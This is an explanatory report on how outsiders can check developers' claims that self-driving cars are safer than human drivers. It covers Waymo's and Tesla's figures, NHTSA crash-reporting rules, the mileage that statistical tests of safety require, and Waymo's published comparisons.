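# How outsiders can check a company's claim that its AI system is safer than humans

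## What a safer-than-human claim says and what outsiders can see

A safer-than-human claim is a developer's statement that its AI system causes or suffers less harm than people doing the same task. Outsiders have had the most practice checking such claims about self-driving cars. American companies must report many of these cars' crashes to the federal government, and police forces and highway agencies already count human drivers' crashes and miles, so outsiders have at least some data on both the cars and human drivers.

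Waymo and Tesla have made claims that sound nearly identical. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several American cities, calls its vehicles "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver" (Axios, *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*). Tesla's chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, told investors in July 2025 that "a car on FSD being 10x safer" would drive sales. FSD is Full Self-Driving (Supervised), software that steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises. According to Reuters (2026), Tesla's board chair, Robyn Denholm, repeated the figure at a shareholder meeting that November, where the chief executive, Elon Musk, showed a chart with a more modest one, "85% less crashes".

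The two figures of ten are based on different crashes on different roads, with different human drivers as the comparison, and only one is for a car that drives itself.

### The four parts of the claim

To test either statement, an outsider has to establish the harm counted, the exposure, the human benchmark and the conditions of use. Changing any of them can change the answer by a large factor.

"Safer" needs an event to count, and the choice of event matters a great deal. Waymo publishes its figures on a website, the Safety Impact Hub, and counts every crash regardless of who was at fault|

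Under the counting rule in Waymo (2026), a driver who runs into the back of a stationary robotaxi adds to Waymo's crash total. Through June 2026, Waymo reports 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers. For crashes with any reported injury, it reports 0.67 against 3.77. A fractional reduction of *p* makes a system 1/(1 − *p*) times safer, so the 95% cut in serious-injury crashes becomes the "20x fewer" that Waymo advertises, while the 82% cut in injury crashes makes the system between five and six times safer. By the company's own numbers, "more than 10 times safer" is true for serious injuries but not for injuries in general.

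Exposure is how much the system drove. A crash count means little unless it is divided by miles driven. Waymo reports 271.3 million rider-only miles, driven with no human at the wheel, through June 2026 and breaks them down by city. Exposure is harder to define for a system that drivers switch on and off, because the analyst also needs a rule for deciding which crashes to attribute to it. Tesla counts a crash against FSD if the software was on within five seconds of the impact, while federal reporting rules use 30 seconds.

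Companies also choose how to define the "average human driver". Waymo uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the cities where it operates, and weights them towards the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most. Tesla uses the whole American fleet, whose average vehicle is 12.8 years old, while the average Tesla is 4.1 years old. Neither company can get a full count of human crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, says in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes are never reported.

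A safety result applies only to the conditions in which it was measured. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, and its comparison covers five metropolitan areas, though its taxis were running in 11 by May 2026. According to Tesla's own data, drivers use FSD mostly on highways, where cars crash far less often per mile than on city streets. IIHS president David Harkey judged Waymo's cars safer than human drivers, but "on a limited scale".

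### Level 2 and Level 4

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (all driving, everywhere). The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) uses these levels in its rules. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a Level 2 system can control steering and speed at the same time in some circumstances, but the human driver must remain "fully and continuously engaged". Tesla's FSD, General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise are Level 2 systems. A Level 4 system, such as the one in Waymo's taxis, does all the driving within set limits (its "operational design domain"), and anyone inside is a passenger. Level 3 cars, which drive themselves but can call on a human to take over, are very rare, and Level 5 cars do not exist.

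A Level 2 car's crash rate depends on both the software and the driver supervising it. Leaving aside crashes that other road users cause, the car crashes when the software makes a dangerous error and the driver fails to correct it. In an invented example, one system makes ten such errors per million miles, and drivers catch 95% of them. A better system makes only one per million miles, but its drivers pay less attention because it works so well, and they catch only half. Both systems would have half a crash per million miles, so nobody could tell from their crash rates that the first would crash ten times as often without a driver.

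Two former Tesla employees told Reuters about video clips in which drivers took over at the last second after FSD failed to recognise pedestrians in crosswalks. Reuters did not see the clips. If the descriptions are right, Tesla's crash count does not include those errors, because the drivers prevented the crashes.

Supervision can also make driving less safe. IIHS warns that the monotony of watching an automated system wears down drivers' attention and that many drivers trust the system too much. Drivers also choose when to use the software, and research cited by Reuters found that they often avoid it in complicated traffic. So the record of a Level 2 system sets neither a lower nor an upper limit on how safely the software would drive alone. The record can support a claim about people who drive with FSD, if the comparison is otherwise fair, but Tesla's executives were claiming more than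 that.

### How the federal crash reports work

NHTSA issued Standing General Order 2021-01 (the SGO) in June 2021, and it is now the only national source of crash reports on automated driving. The order binds only the companies it names, and private owners have no duties under it. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), it names 106 companies, including carmakers, software developers and operators of driverless fleets.

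A company must report a crash on a public road if it meets the severity rules below and the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. The company must therefore still report such a crash if the driver took the wheel ten seconds before the collision. The duty starts when the company has notice of the crash. Under NHTSA's definition, a customer complaint, a news story or a lawsuit counts as notice, even if the company has verified nothing. Late, incomplete or untruthful reporting can bring penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

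NHTSA loosened the rules in an amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025. The main changes, which NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* set out, were these:

| Event | Before the amendment | Since the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Death or hospital treatment | Report within one day, update within ten | Report within five days |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user involved | Report within one day, update within ten | Report within five days, if a vehicle struck that person |
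| Airbag deployment | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| Tow-away | Report within five days, Levels 2 and 4 | Report within five days, Level 4 only |
| Lesser crash with property damage | Monthly report of every crash, Level 4 only | Monthly report, Level 4 only, if damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated car struck something |

(The Level 4 rules also cover the few Level 3 cars.)

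Under the rule in the last row, a company must report a crash in which its robotaxi backs into a van and does $600 of damage, but not one in which the van backs into the stationary robotaxi and does the same damage. NHTSA wanted to filter out minor bumps to stationary cars, which seldom help it to find defects. No database of human crashes has such a rule, so Waymo (2025) stopped comparing its rate of crashes with any property damage to a human benchmark. Comparisons of injury and airbag crashes still work because companies must still report all of those crashes. Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, objected in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) that the new version does little about companies that underreport.

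Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three fields of a crash report confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the narrative. Outsiders lose the most information when the narrative is withheld, because it is the free-text account of how the crash happened. Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts these details, according to a letter from Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal (Office of Senator Markey, 2026).

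The SGO has a larger gap, because companies do not have to disclose how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, NHTSA's public page on the data, says the counts are not adjusted for exposure, so a company with 100 crashes may be far safer than one with ten. For Level 2 cars, even the counts are unreliable. Most of these cars belong to private owners, and a manufacturer may never learn of a crash unless the car transmits data or the owner gets in touch. Ranking manufacturers by Level 2 crash counts would therefore partly measure how well their cars transmit crash data.

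In spring 2026, several commenters asked NHTSA to collect more data under the SGO. NHTSA replied that May that the SGO was "an early-warning mechanism" for safety defects and was not designed to support "apples-to-apples" scorecards. It declined to require companies to report mileage or near misses, or to require independent verification, citing the burden on companies and, for verification, the delay as well. It can still demand mileage when it investigates a particular company.

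This design is reasonable for finding defects, since an investigator needs prompt accounts of individual crashes more than a rate. But companies advertise rates, and the regulator does not routinely collect the data needed to check them. The two senators made this objection in June 2026 and asked NHTSA to require mileage, fleet size and the methods behind any public safety claim. Some of this may change, as NHTSA plans to turn the SGO into a permanent regulation. The regulatory agenda on the Office of Management and Budget's website also lists a separate NHTSA rulemaking on driverless systems, which would identify metrics to track safety outcomes.

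### What is public and what is not

An outsider who wants to check a claim today can obtain:

- SGO crash reports, which NHTSA publishes monthly as spreadsheets. They give the company, the vehicle model, the month, the type of road, what the car collided with and the narrative, if the company has not had it redacted.
- California's crash reports. Since 2014 the state has required companies that test self-driving cars to report any crash with an injury or property damage.
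- Police reports, through public-records requests. Waymo itself uses them to decide which of its crashes caused serious injuries, because its human benchmark also relies on police judgements of severity.
- State records of human drivers' crashes and mileage.
- Waymo's rider-only mileage by city, together with the identifiers of the SGO reports behind its figures, so that others can redo the sums.

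The companies keep the following to themselves:

- Sensor logs and most video of crashes.
- Near misses, which no federal rule obliges them to report.
- Mileage, for nearly every company except Waymo. IIHS identified 70 crashes involving Cruise, Zoox and other companies that were serious enough for a person to report to the police, and could not turn them into a crash rate.
- Internal tests and performance figures. Former employees told Reuters that two large screens in a Tesla office in Utah displayed the miles FSD drove between driver interventions. Tesla also keeps the crash data behind its safety statistics secret.

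The lists overlap somewhat because some published figures come from private records. For instance, Waymo reports that 41% of its SGO collisions changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour. It calculates that figure from its own cars' sensor data, so outsiders can read the result but can't repeat the calculation.

### Four views of what counts as proof

People who accept these facts still disagree about what would prove a safer-than-human claim. Some argue that no feasible amount of driving can prove it, because the worst crashes are so rare. Others, including IIHS's researchers, think public crash records are enough once a company discloses its mileage. Companies tend to regard analysis of their own fleets as the best evidence, because nobody else has such detailed data. Still others want an independent auditor to examine the private records before anyone relies on the company's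 conclusion.

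## The view that test miles cannot prove it: how much driving the statistics require

The best-known argument that driving alone cannot prove a car safer than human drivers comes from Kalra and Paddock at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. *Driving to Safety* (2016) calculated how far a fleet would have to drive before its record was strong evidence of safety. Google's self-driving project, the forerunner of Waymo, had by then driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode without a death. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. At that rate, human drivers would have had about 0.014 deaths over Google's distance, so a record without deaths was almost certain whether or not the cars were safer than human drivers.

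The reasoning is older than self-driving cars. Two 1993 papers applied it to safety-critical software such as flight controls, one by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA and the other by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini in London. Aircraft makers were aiming for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, and both papers concluded that testing could not establish a rate that low. In a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Strigini recalls that the flying done before an aircraft's certification added almost nothing to whatever confidence people already had. Human drivers set an easier standard, since the 2013 death rate works out at about 270 per billion hours at 25 miles per hour.

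### The zero-failure bound

The simplest calculation assumes a record with no deaths. Suppose deaths occur at a constant rate of *r* per mile, and that what happens in one mile doesn't affect any other. The chance of no death is 1 − *r* in one mile and (1 − *r*)ⁿ in *n* miles. When *r* is very small, the latter is almost exactly exp(−*rn*).

Now take a fleet that is exactly as deadly as human drivers. A tester who wants 95% confidence needs a distance that such a fleet would complete without a death only 5% of the time:

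exp(−*rn*) = 0.05

*rn* = −ln(0.05) = 3.0

*n* = 3.0 / *r* = 3.0 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) = 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. A higher confidence level requires more miles. At 50% confidence, a level carmakers sometimes use for components, 64 million miles would be enough, while 99% would take 422 million.

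Even 275 million miles without a death would show only, at 95% confidence, that the fleet is no deadlier than people. To show that it is ten times safer, the company would need 2.75 billion miles without a death. If deaths occur, the distance needed to match the human rate rises to 435 million miles after one death and 578 million after two.

### Measuring a rate and detecting an improvement

Since real fleets will have deaths, Kalra and Paddock next worked out how far a fleet must drive to measure its death rate to within 20%. A count of rare, independent events has a standard deviation of about the square root of the count. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard deviations either side of the count, so for *x* deaths the margin of error, as a fraction of the count, is 1.96/√*x*. Setting that fraction to 0.2 gives *x* = (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million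 miles, a fleet would have 96 deaths in 8.8 billion miles, which would take the hundred cars about 400 years to drive.

Kalra and Paddock's last calculation is the closest to what companies claim. Suppose a fleet is 20% safer than people, with 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would have about 54 deaths and the fleet would average 43. By their approximation, 43 is just low enough to rule out the human rate with 95% confidence. But chance will push the fleet's count above 43 about half the time, and the study will then fail to detect a real improvement, so its statistical power is only 50%.

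To raise the power to 80%, the fleet has to drive further, so that the gap between the two expected counts grows relative to the chance variation. With *h* for the human rate and *s* for the system's rate, the distance is:

*n* = *s* × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (*h* − *s*))²

The 1.645 comes from the 95% confidence level and the 0.842 from the 80% power. The formula gives 11 billion miles, over which human drivers would have 124 deaths and the fleet 99. Detecting a smaller improvement takes many more miles because the gap *h* − *s* is squared in the formula. For a fleet only 5% safer, Kalra and Paddock get 215 billion miles, which they call "almost ludicrous".

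The same formulas give far smaller distances for more common harms:

| Goal, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the rate is no higher than the human one, with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
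| Detect a 20% improvement, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Each row needs roughly the same number of events in every column. Reported injuries are 71 times as common as deaths, so they accumulate 71 times as fast. (One crash can injure several people, which breaks the assumption of independent events, so the true distances for injuries are somewhat longer.)

Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as known exactly and warned that this made their distances too short. Sampling error in the human rate matters little, however. Waymo recalculated one of its own comparisons with human benchmarks of different sizes and found that the confidence interval barely changed once the benchmark covered more than 100 million miles. Human drivers in a large city cover billions. Kalra and Paddock's other two reasons for doubting the human rate are harder to address, because more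 miles do not remove them. People fail to report many crashes, and the rate changes over time, having fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

### Deaths in Waymo's crashes

Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles by June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the zero-failure bound. At the 2013 national rate, 2.96 deaths would be expected over those miles. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) gives a rate of one death per 80 million miles, at which 3.4 deaths would be expected.

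Two fatal crashes involving empty Waymos are well documented. On 19 January 2025, a Waymo was waiting at a red light in San Francisco when a human-driven SUV hit the line of cars at high speed. The six-car pileup killed one person, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. On 14 September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025) relays Waymo's account that another vehicle struck the rider less than a second later and drove off. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018, but it had a safety driver at the wheel, according to NBC Bay Area.

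Waymo does not publish deaths as a separate category, but its other figures limit how many there can have been. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than expected from the human benchmark, a difference of 55, which means about 58 expected crashes and three actual ones. According to the city figures, one of the three was in the Phoenix area, which includes Tempe, and two were in San Francisco. So the comparison probably includes the two known fatal crashes and one more that caused a serious injury or death. It could still miss a death, because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it obtains the police report, and it does not count crashes in which nothing touched its car.

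With two deaths in 271.3 million miles, the 95% confidence interval for Waymo's death rate is 0.09 to 2.7 per 100 million miles, which is from a twelfth of the national rate to about two and a half times that rate. A fleet with the national death rate would have two or fewer deaths over this distance 43% of the time. The count therefore can't show whether Waymo's cars prevent deaths. Waymo's director of safety research, Trent Victor, told Zipper that there was "not yet sufficient mileage" to draw statistical conclusions about fatal crashes alone.

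The same two deaths made Waymo look worse than average when it had driven fewer miles. Matthew Raifman, a road-safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, divided the 127 million miles Waymo had then driven by two and got one death per 64 million miles, worse than the national figure of one per 80 million. Raifman agreed that Waymo had not driven enough for clear conclusions. A fleet with the national death rate would have had two or more deaths over that distance 47% of the time. Dividing the later mileage by two gives one death per 136 million miles, so Waymo now looks better than average, but there is still too little evidence to be sure.

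Raifman's division also mixes two units. The national rate counts each death once and divides by the miles of every vehicle on the road. A count of deaths in crashes involving Waymos assigns the whole death to Waymo, however many other vehicles were involved. If the six cars in the San Francisco pileup had belonged to six companies, and each company had counted deaths this way, their totals would have added up to six deaths instead of one. Waymo illustrates the problem using national figures for police-reported crashes of all kinds. In 2022 there were 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A consistent comparison would use the number of vehicles in fatal crashes per mile for both Waymos and human-driven vehicles.

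AGI Friday's *Tesla Robotaxis vs Human Drivers (and Waymos and Zooxes)* describes another remedy, which is to divide each death equally among the vehicles involved. Waymo's share would be a sixth of the San Francisco death and a third of the Tempe one, or half a death, compared with about three at the national rate. AGI Friday gave an earlier ratio of this kind, 3.2 to one in Waymo's favour, and called it "almost meaningless" because there was too little data. That is still true, since today's sixfold gap comes from the same two crashes.

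A third rule would count only deaths that the vehicle's own driving caused. Based on published accounts of the two known crashes, Waymo would then have none. A fleet that caused deaths at the full national rate would have a 5.2% chance of driving 271.3 million miles without causing one, so Waymo would fall just short of 95% confidence. But this rule needs a benchmark lower than the national rate, because pedestrians and others cause some deaths, and the result would depend on judgements of fault. An analyst has to choose the rule before looking at the crashes, because the choice can change the result.

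### Using more frequent harms

One reply to Kalra and Paddock is to count events more common than deaths. Their table supports this, and they accepted that crash rates could be compared statistically, if slowly. They estimated that detecting a 20% improvement in reported crashes would take 65 million miles. Waymo has since driven four times that distance, and its measured reductions are much larger than 20%.

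Zipper nevertheless concludes that nobody knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash. The small number of deaths can't support that conclusion, because crashes are far more common than deaths. Kelsey Piper made this objection in The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, citing reductions of 80% to 90% on a wide range of measures. Zipper has other reasons for doubt, such as the slow streets on which Waymo mostly drives, but these concern whether the comparison is fair, which more miles would not settle.

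Applying a result for common harms to deaths requires assuming that deaths fall in proportion, and Waymo's figures for serious crashes show why that assumption needs checking. Over Waymo's distance, human drivers would have had about three deaths, by the national death rate, and 58 crashes with a serious injury or death. A fleet could therefore report a 95% reduction in the combined category by eliminating nearly all the non-fatal crashes, without preventing any deaths. Waymo had three crashes in this category, and two appear to be the known fatal ones.

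Three crashes are far too few to conclude that Waymo's serious crashes are unusually deadly. There is also good reason to expect fewer deaths, because Kalra and Paddock note that alcohol plays a part in 41% of fatal crashes and distraction in 10%, and neither affects software. But a robotaxi still shares the road with drunk and distracted drivers, and in both known fatal crashes someone else ran into the robotaxi.

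### Evidence from before the driving

Strigini accepts Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic but thinks their starting point is unrealistic. They ignore everything about a car except the miles it has driven, but no company would put a car on the road without first designing and testing it for safety. Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues instead use Bayesian inference, in which the assessor starts with a degree of confidence in the car's safety and updates it as the car drives more miles.

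Different assessors start from different beliefs, and an optimistic one can make almost any record look sufficient. The method is "conservative" because it asks the assessor for very little and assumes the worst about the rest. In its simplest form, the assessor states only a confidence *c* that the car meets some engineering goal, a death rate of *g* or less. Of all the beliefs consistent with that statement, the least favourable is that the car either just meets the goal or is only slightly worse than a human driver, since such a car is the hardest kind of unsafe car to expose. After *n* miles without a death, the confidence that the car is at least as safe as people, whose rate is *h*, is then:

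*c* exp(−*gn*) / [*c* exp(−*gn*) + (1 − *c*) exp(−*hn*)]

An assessor who starts out 90% confident that a car meets a goal of one tenth of the human death rate needs 76 million death-free miles to become 95% confident that the car is no deadlier than people. An assessor who starts at 50% needs 300 million miles, more than in Kalra and Paddock's bound, and one who starts at 10% needs 524 million. Prior evidence therefore shortens the test only if it is already strong. Strigini makes the same point in the message Jones quotes, writing that "confidence after seeing safe operation depends heavily on" the confidence one can justify beforehand.

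The formula also assumes that the car and its use stay the same, and that no one has died. Once there have been deaths, the assessor must assume a minimum for the true death rate. Otherwise the worst case includes cars so safe that the observed deaths would have been almost impossible, and the calculation fails.

For outsiders, the main difficulty is justifying *c*. The evidence for it is design documents, test results and records of the errors engineers found and fixed, and the company holds nearly all of it. Someone inside Waymo might defend a starting confidence of 90%, but an outsider who accepts that figure on Waymo's word has assumed much of what the miles were supposed to prove.

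### Large fleets

Derek Jones, a software engineering researcher, called the 400-year calculation "just silly" because it assumes only 100 cars. Jones calculated that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years.

Waymo's growth partly supports this. Waymo had driven 170.7 million rider-only miles by December 2025 and added just over 100 million in the next six months, about nine times the pace of Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet. Even at Waymo's pace, reaching 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years.

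Waymo may not need 11 billion miles, because that figure is for detecting a 20% improvement, and a larger one could be detected much sooner. If Waymo's true death rate is 80% below the national rate, it would expect 1.3 deaths over 578 million miles, compared with 6.3 for human drivers. It would have an 87% chance of recording two or fewer, which is few enough to conclude with 95% confidence that its rate is below the national one. At its recent pace, Waymo will reach that distance around the end of 2027. A third death would raise the required distance to about 710 million miles. Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Zipper that clear comparisons would be possible at around 2 billion miles. By then, a test would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a death rate half the national one.

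So large fleets weaken the claim that companies cannot drive enough miles, but they do not help with the decision Kalra and Paddock had in mind, which was whether to release the cars. A company gathers hundreds of millions of miles by putting its cars among the public, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would kill people while the company gathered the evidence. Kalra and Paddock therefore recommended pilot schemes, with rules that regulators revise as evidence arrives.

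Jones also points to the million or more cars Tesla sells each year. Their owners supervise the software, so the miles these cars drive can't count toward a driverless total.

### New software and new cities

These calculations assume that every mile tests the same system, yet companies change their software constantly. Koopman told Zipper companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates, because a bad one could make a safe car dangerous overnight. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, suggested a flawed update might be to blame. Waymo declined to address that possibility directly and said it tests every major update rigorously.

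Waymo pools all its rider-only miles, arguing that splitting them would reduce statistical power. It adds that researchers routinely pool different manufacturers' versions of a technology such as automatic braking. Pooling fairly measures what the fleet has done so far, but it can mislead about the software now on the road. If Waymo's cars had a quarter of the national death rate until the end of 2025 and double the national rate afterwards, the expected number of deaths by June 2026 would be 2.7. That is slightly fewer than for a fleet at the national rate throughout, so the total would not reveal the increase.

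Restarting the count after every update also creates a problem, because a company that updates its software every few months would never accumulate enough miles to support a conclusion about deaths. If the count had restarted in January 2026, Waymo would have had about 100 million miles by June, and a fleet with the national death rate would have had a one-in-three chance of no deaths over that distance. Counting some of the old miles is reasonable when most of the system carries over, but how many depends on what changed, and only the company knows that in detail. Strigini and colleagues have extended their method to cover changes in a car or its use, and report that strong claims remain hard to prove.

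For common harms, restarting the mileage count with each major software version would be practical. Waymo now drives 65 million miles in about 17 weeks, so outsiders could check each version for a 20% improvement in reported crashes if they knew its mileage. They can already get the version from federal crash reports. The report on the Tempe death, republished in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, lists the software as "5th Generation ADS, Version 10", and one on a crash in May 2026, also on Platform Aeronaut, lists Version 11. But Waymo breaks down its mileage by city, not by version, so outsiders can't calculate each version's crash rate.

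Moving to new places raises the same problem. On the streets Waymo uses, human drivers' rate of serious crashes is about four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, and none of the cities in Waymo's comparison gets much snow. New roads can also bring new kinds of error. In October 2025, a routing mistake sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in a traffic lane. According to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), an SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Driving on city streets, however many miles, could not have shown how the car behaves when stranded on a freeway.

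A death rate that includes deaths in a new city must also include the miles driven there. In August 2026 a man died in Dallas after a car hit him and threw him into a Waymo (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). Adding that death to the two earlier ones and dividing by 271.3 million miles would overstate Waymo's death rate, because that mileage stops in June and leaves out Dallas.

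### Simulation

Kalra and Paddock hoped that simulation and other accelerated tests would make up for the shortage of test miles. Because crashes are rare, these tests expose the driving software to dangerous situations far more often than ordinary driving would. The analyst then weights each result by how common the situation is on the road. A few thousand well-chosen simulated encounters can in principle provide more evidence about deaths than millions of uneventful miles.

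Waymo has similarly reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of one driver at a time. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These results are a reason to expect fewer deaths, but the study covers only crashes that human drivers have had. It cannot show how often the software would cause crashes that a human driver would not, such as by stopping in a freeway lane.

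To repeat such a test, an outsider would need the version of the software that is on the road, a realistic model of what the car's sensors would detect, and the frequency of each dangerous situation. Public crash records help only with the frequencies. The developer holds the software and the sensor data, and a simulation that used a substitute for either would not measure the safety of the system on the road.

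## The view that public crash records and disclosed mileage are enough

An outsider can compare an AI system's crash rate with that of human drivers without the developer's software or sensor data. The comparison requires only the number of crashes and miles driven for each. State records provide both numbers for human drivers, and the SGO provides the company's crashes, so anyone can calculate the two rates once the company discloses its mileage.

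*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), a paper on measuring AI systems already in use, ranks crashes per mile above bare incident counts as evidence. It adds that a fair comparison also requires the crashes and miles for the AI system and for human drivers to come from similar places, roads and conditions. Waymo is the best test of whether crash records and mileage are enough, because it discloses its driverless mileage.

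### How Waymo builds its comparison

For its Safety Impact Hub, Waymo starts from the crash reports it files under the SGO. It counts a crash as an injury crash if the report alleges an injury to anyone, inside or outside the Waymo. Airbag deployments have their own field on the form. Waymo counts a crash as a serious-injury crash if the police report records a death or an "incapacitating" injury. It leaves out crashes in which its car was legally parked, because police databases don't count parked cars as vehicles in a crash.

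Waymo builds its human benchmark from state crash and mileage records for the counties where it operates. It divides each city into small map cells so that it can weight the benchmark towards the streets its taxis use. It also raises the human injury-crash rate to allow for the 32% of these crashes that NHTSA estimates go unreported. Without that adjustment, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

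Anyone can download four files from the hub:

- Waymo's rider-only miles in each city
- a list of crashes, with SGO identifiers, dates, locations and outcome categories
- crash counts and comparisons by city, outcome and type of crash
- human crashes, human miles and Waymo miles in each map cell

Waymo's latest figures, announced on 24 September, run through June 2026. Last year it had published its figures through September by mid-December, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025), so the next set is probably due within weeks.

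### What outsiders can recompute

| Ingredient | Source | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| List of Waymo's crashes | Waymo's reports to NHTSA | Look up each identifier, and search NHTSA's file for crashes missing from the hub |
| Injuries and airbags | Waymo's entries in those reports | Compare the entries with the narrative, but not with the video |
| Serious injuries | Police reports | Request the same reports |
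| Human crashes and miles | State records | Rebuild the benchmark |
| Waymo's miles | Waymo's own logs | Redo the division, but not check the logs |

The Argument reports that the staff of the newsletter Understanding AI regularly go through Waymo's crash reports and have occasionally found errors in them.

Outsiders can't find a crash that Waymo never reported unless it left some other trace. As Zipper recounts, California regulators fined Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, after concluding that it had been less than truthful about a crash in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver had hit a pedestrian, who landed under a Cruise robotaxi, which then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet to the kerb. A company would struggle to hide a severe crash for long, because victims, police and bystanders also know about it, but it could more easily omit a minor injury.

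### The results to June 2026

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Pedestrian crash with injury | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist crash with injury | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist crash with injury | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The counts in the first three rows are approximate, because they are worked out from the percentages and differences on the hub's front page.

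With a count of three, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying average runs from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes. Dividing by 58 gives between 1% and 15% of the human rate, or a reduction of 85% to 99%. This is strong evidence for a large reduction, but weaker evidence for Waymo's slogan of "more than 10 times safer", because the interval starts at 6.6 times safer. A fleet exactly ten times safer than human drivers would have three or fewer serious crashes over this distance 17% of the time. The interval for the reduction in injury crashes of any severity is much narrower, from 79% to 85%, but it doesn't include the uncertainty in the adjustment for unreported crashes.

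The count of three may also be incomplete. At 170.7 million miles, in December 2025, Waymo reported 92% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Human drivers would have had about 36 over that distance, so Waymo had already had about three. It seems to have had no more in the first half of 2026, when human drivers would have had about 21 over the same miles. This could be luck, since Waymo's earlier rate implies a one-in-six chance of no serious crash in those months. But police reports are most likely to be missing for recent crashes, and Waymo lists a crash as "unknown" until its report arrives.

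An outsider can test how much the "unknown" entries in the downloaded file matter by counting each one as a serious injury. Waymo would need to have missed about 40 serious crashes before its rate became statistically indistinguishable from the human rate.

### Waymo's papers and the Swiss Re study

Waymo's researchers developed the hub's methods in a series of peer-reviewed papers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*, covered 7.14 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Every author worked for Waymo. Kusano and colleagues report 0.41 injury crashes per million miles in the abstract on Waymo's website, against 2.80 for human drivers. That is an 85% reduction, or three crashes where human drivers would have had 20. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a later study by other researchers, cites the journal version's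 figure as 80%, which would be four crashes. At that mileage, a single crash could change the reduction by five percentage points.

The next paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type* (2025), extended the record to 56.7 million miles and sorted the crashes into 11 types. It found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury and 96% fewer at intersections, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*.

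*Where ADS Crashes Differ* checks this pattern without using mileage, by comparing the mix of crash types among driverless cars with the mix among human drivers. If Waymo's intersection crashes have fallen by more than other types, they should make up a smaller share of its crashes than of human drivers' crashes. The paper reports that the results of this method are consistent with those based on mileage. But the mix can't confirm the overall reduction. If Waymo overstated its mileage, the rate for every crash type would look too low by the same proportion, and the mix would stay the same.

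Insurance claims are a different measure of harm. Swiss Re, a reinsurance company, worked with Waymo on a 2024 study of third-party liability claims, in which people seek compensation for an injury or damage. The study covered 25.3 million driverless miles and counted nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury, according to the actuarial paper *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026).

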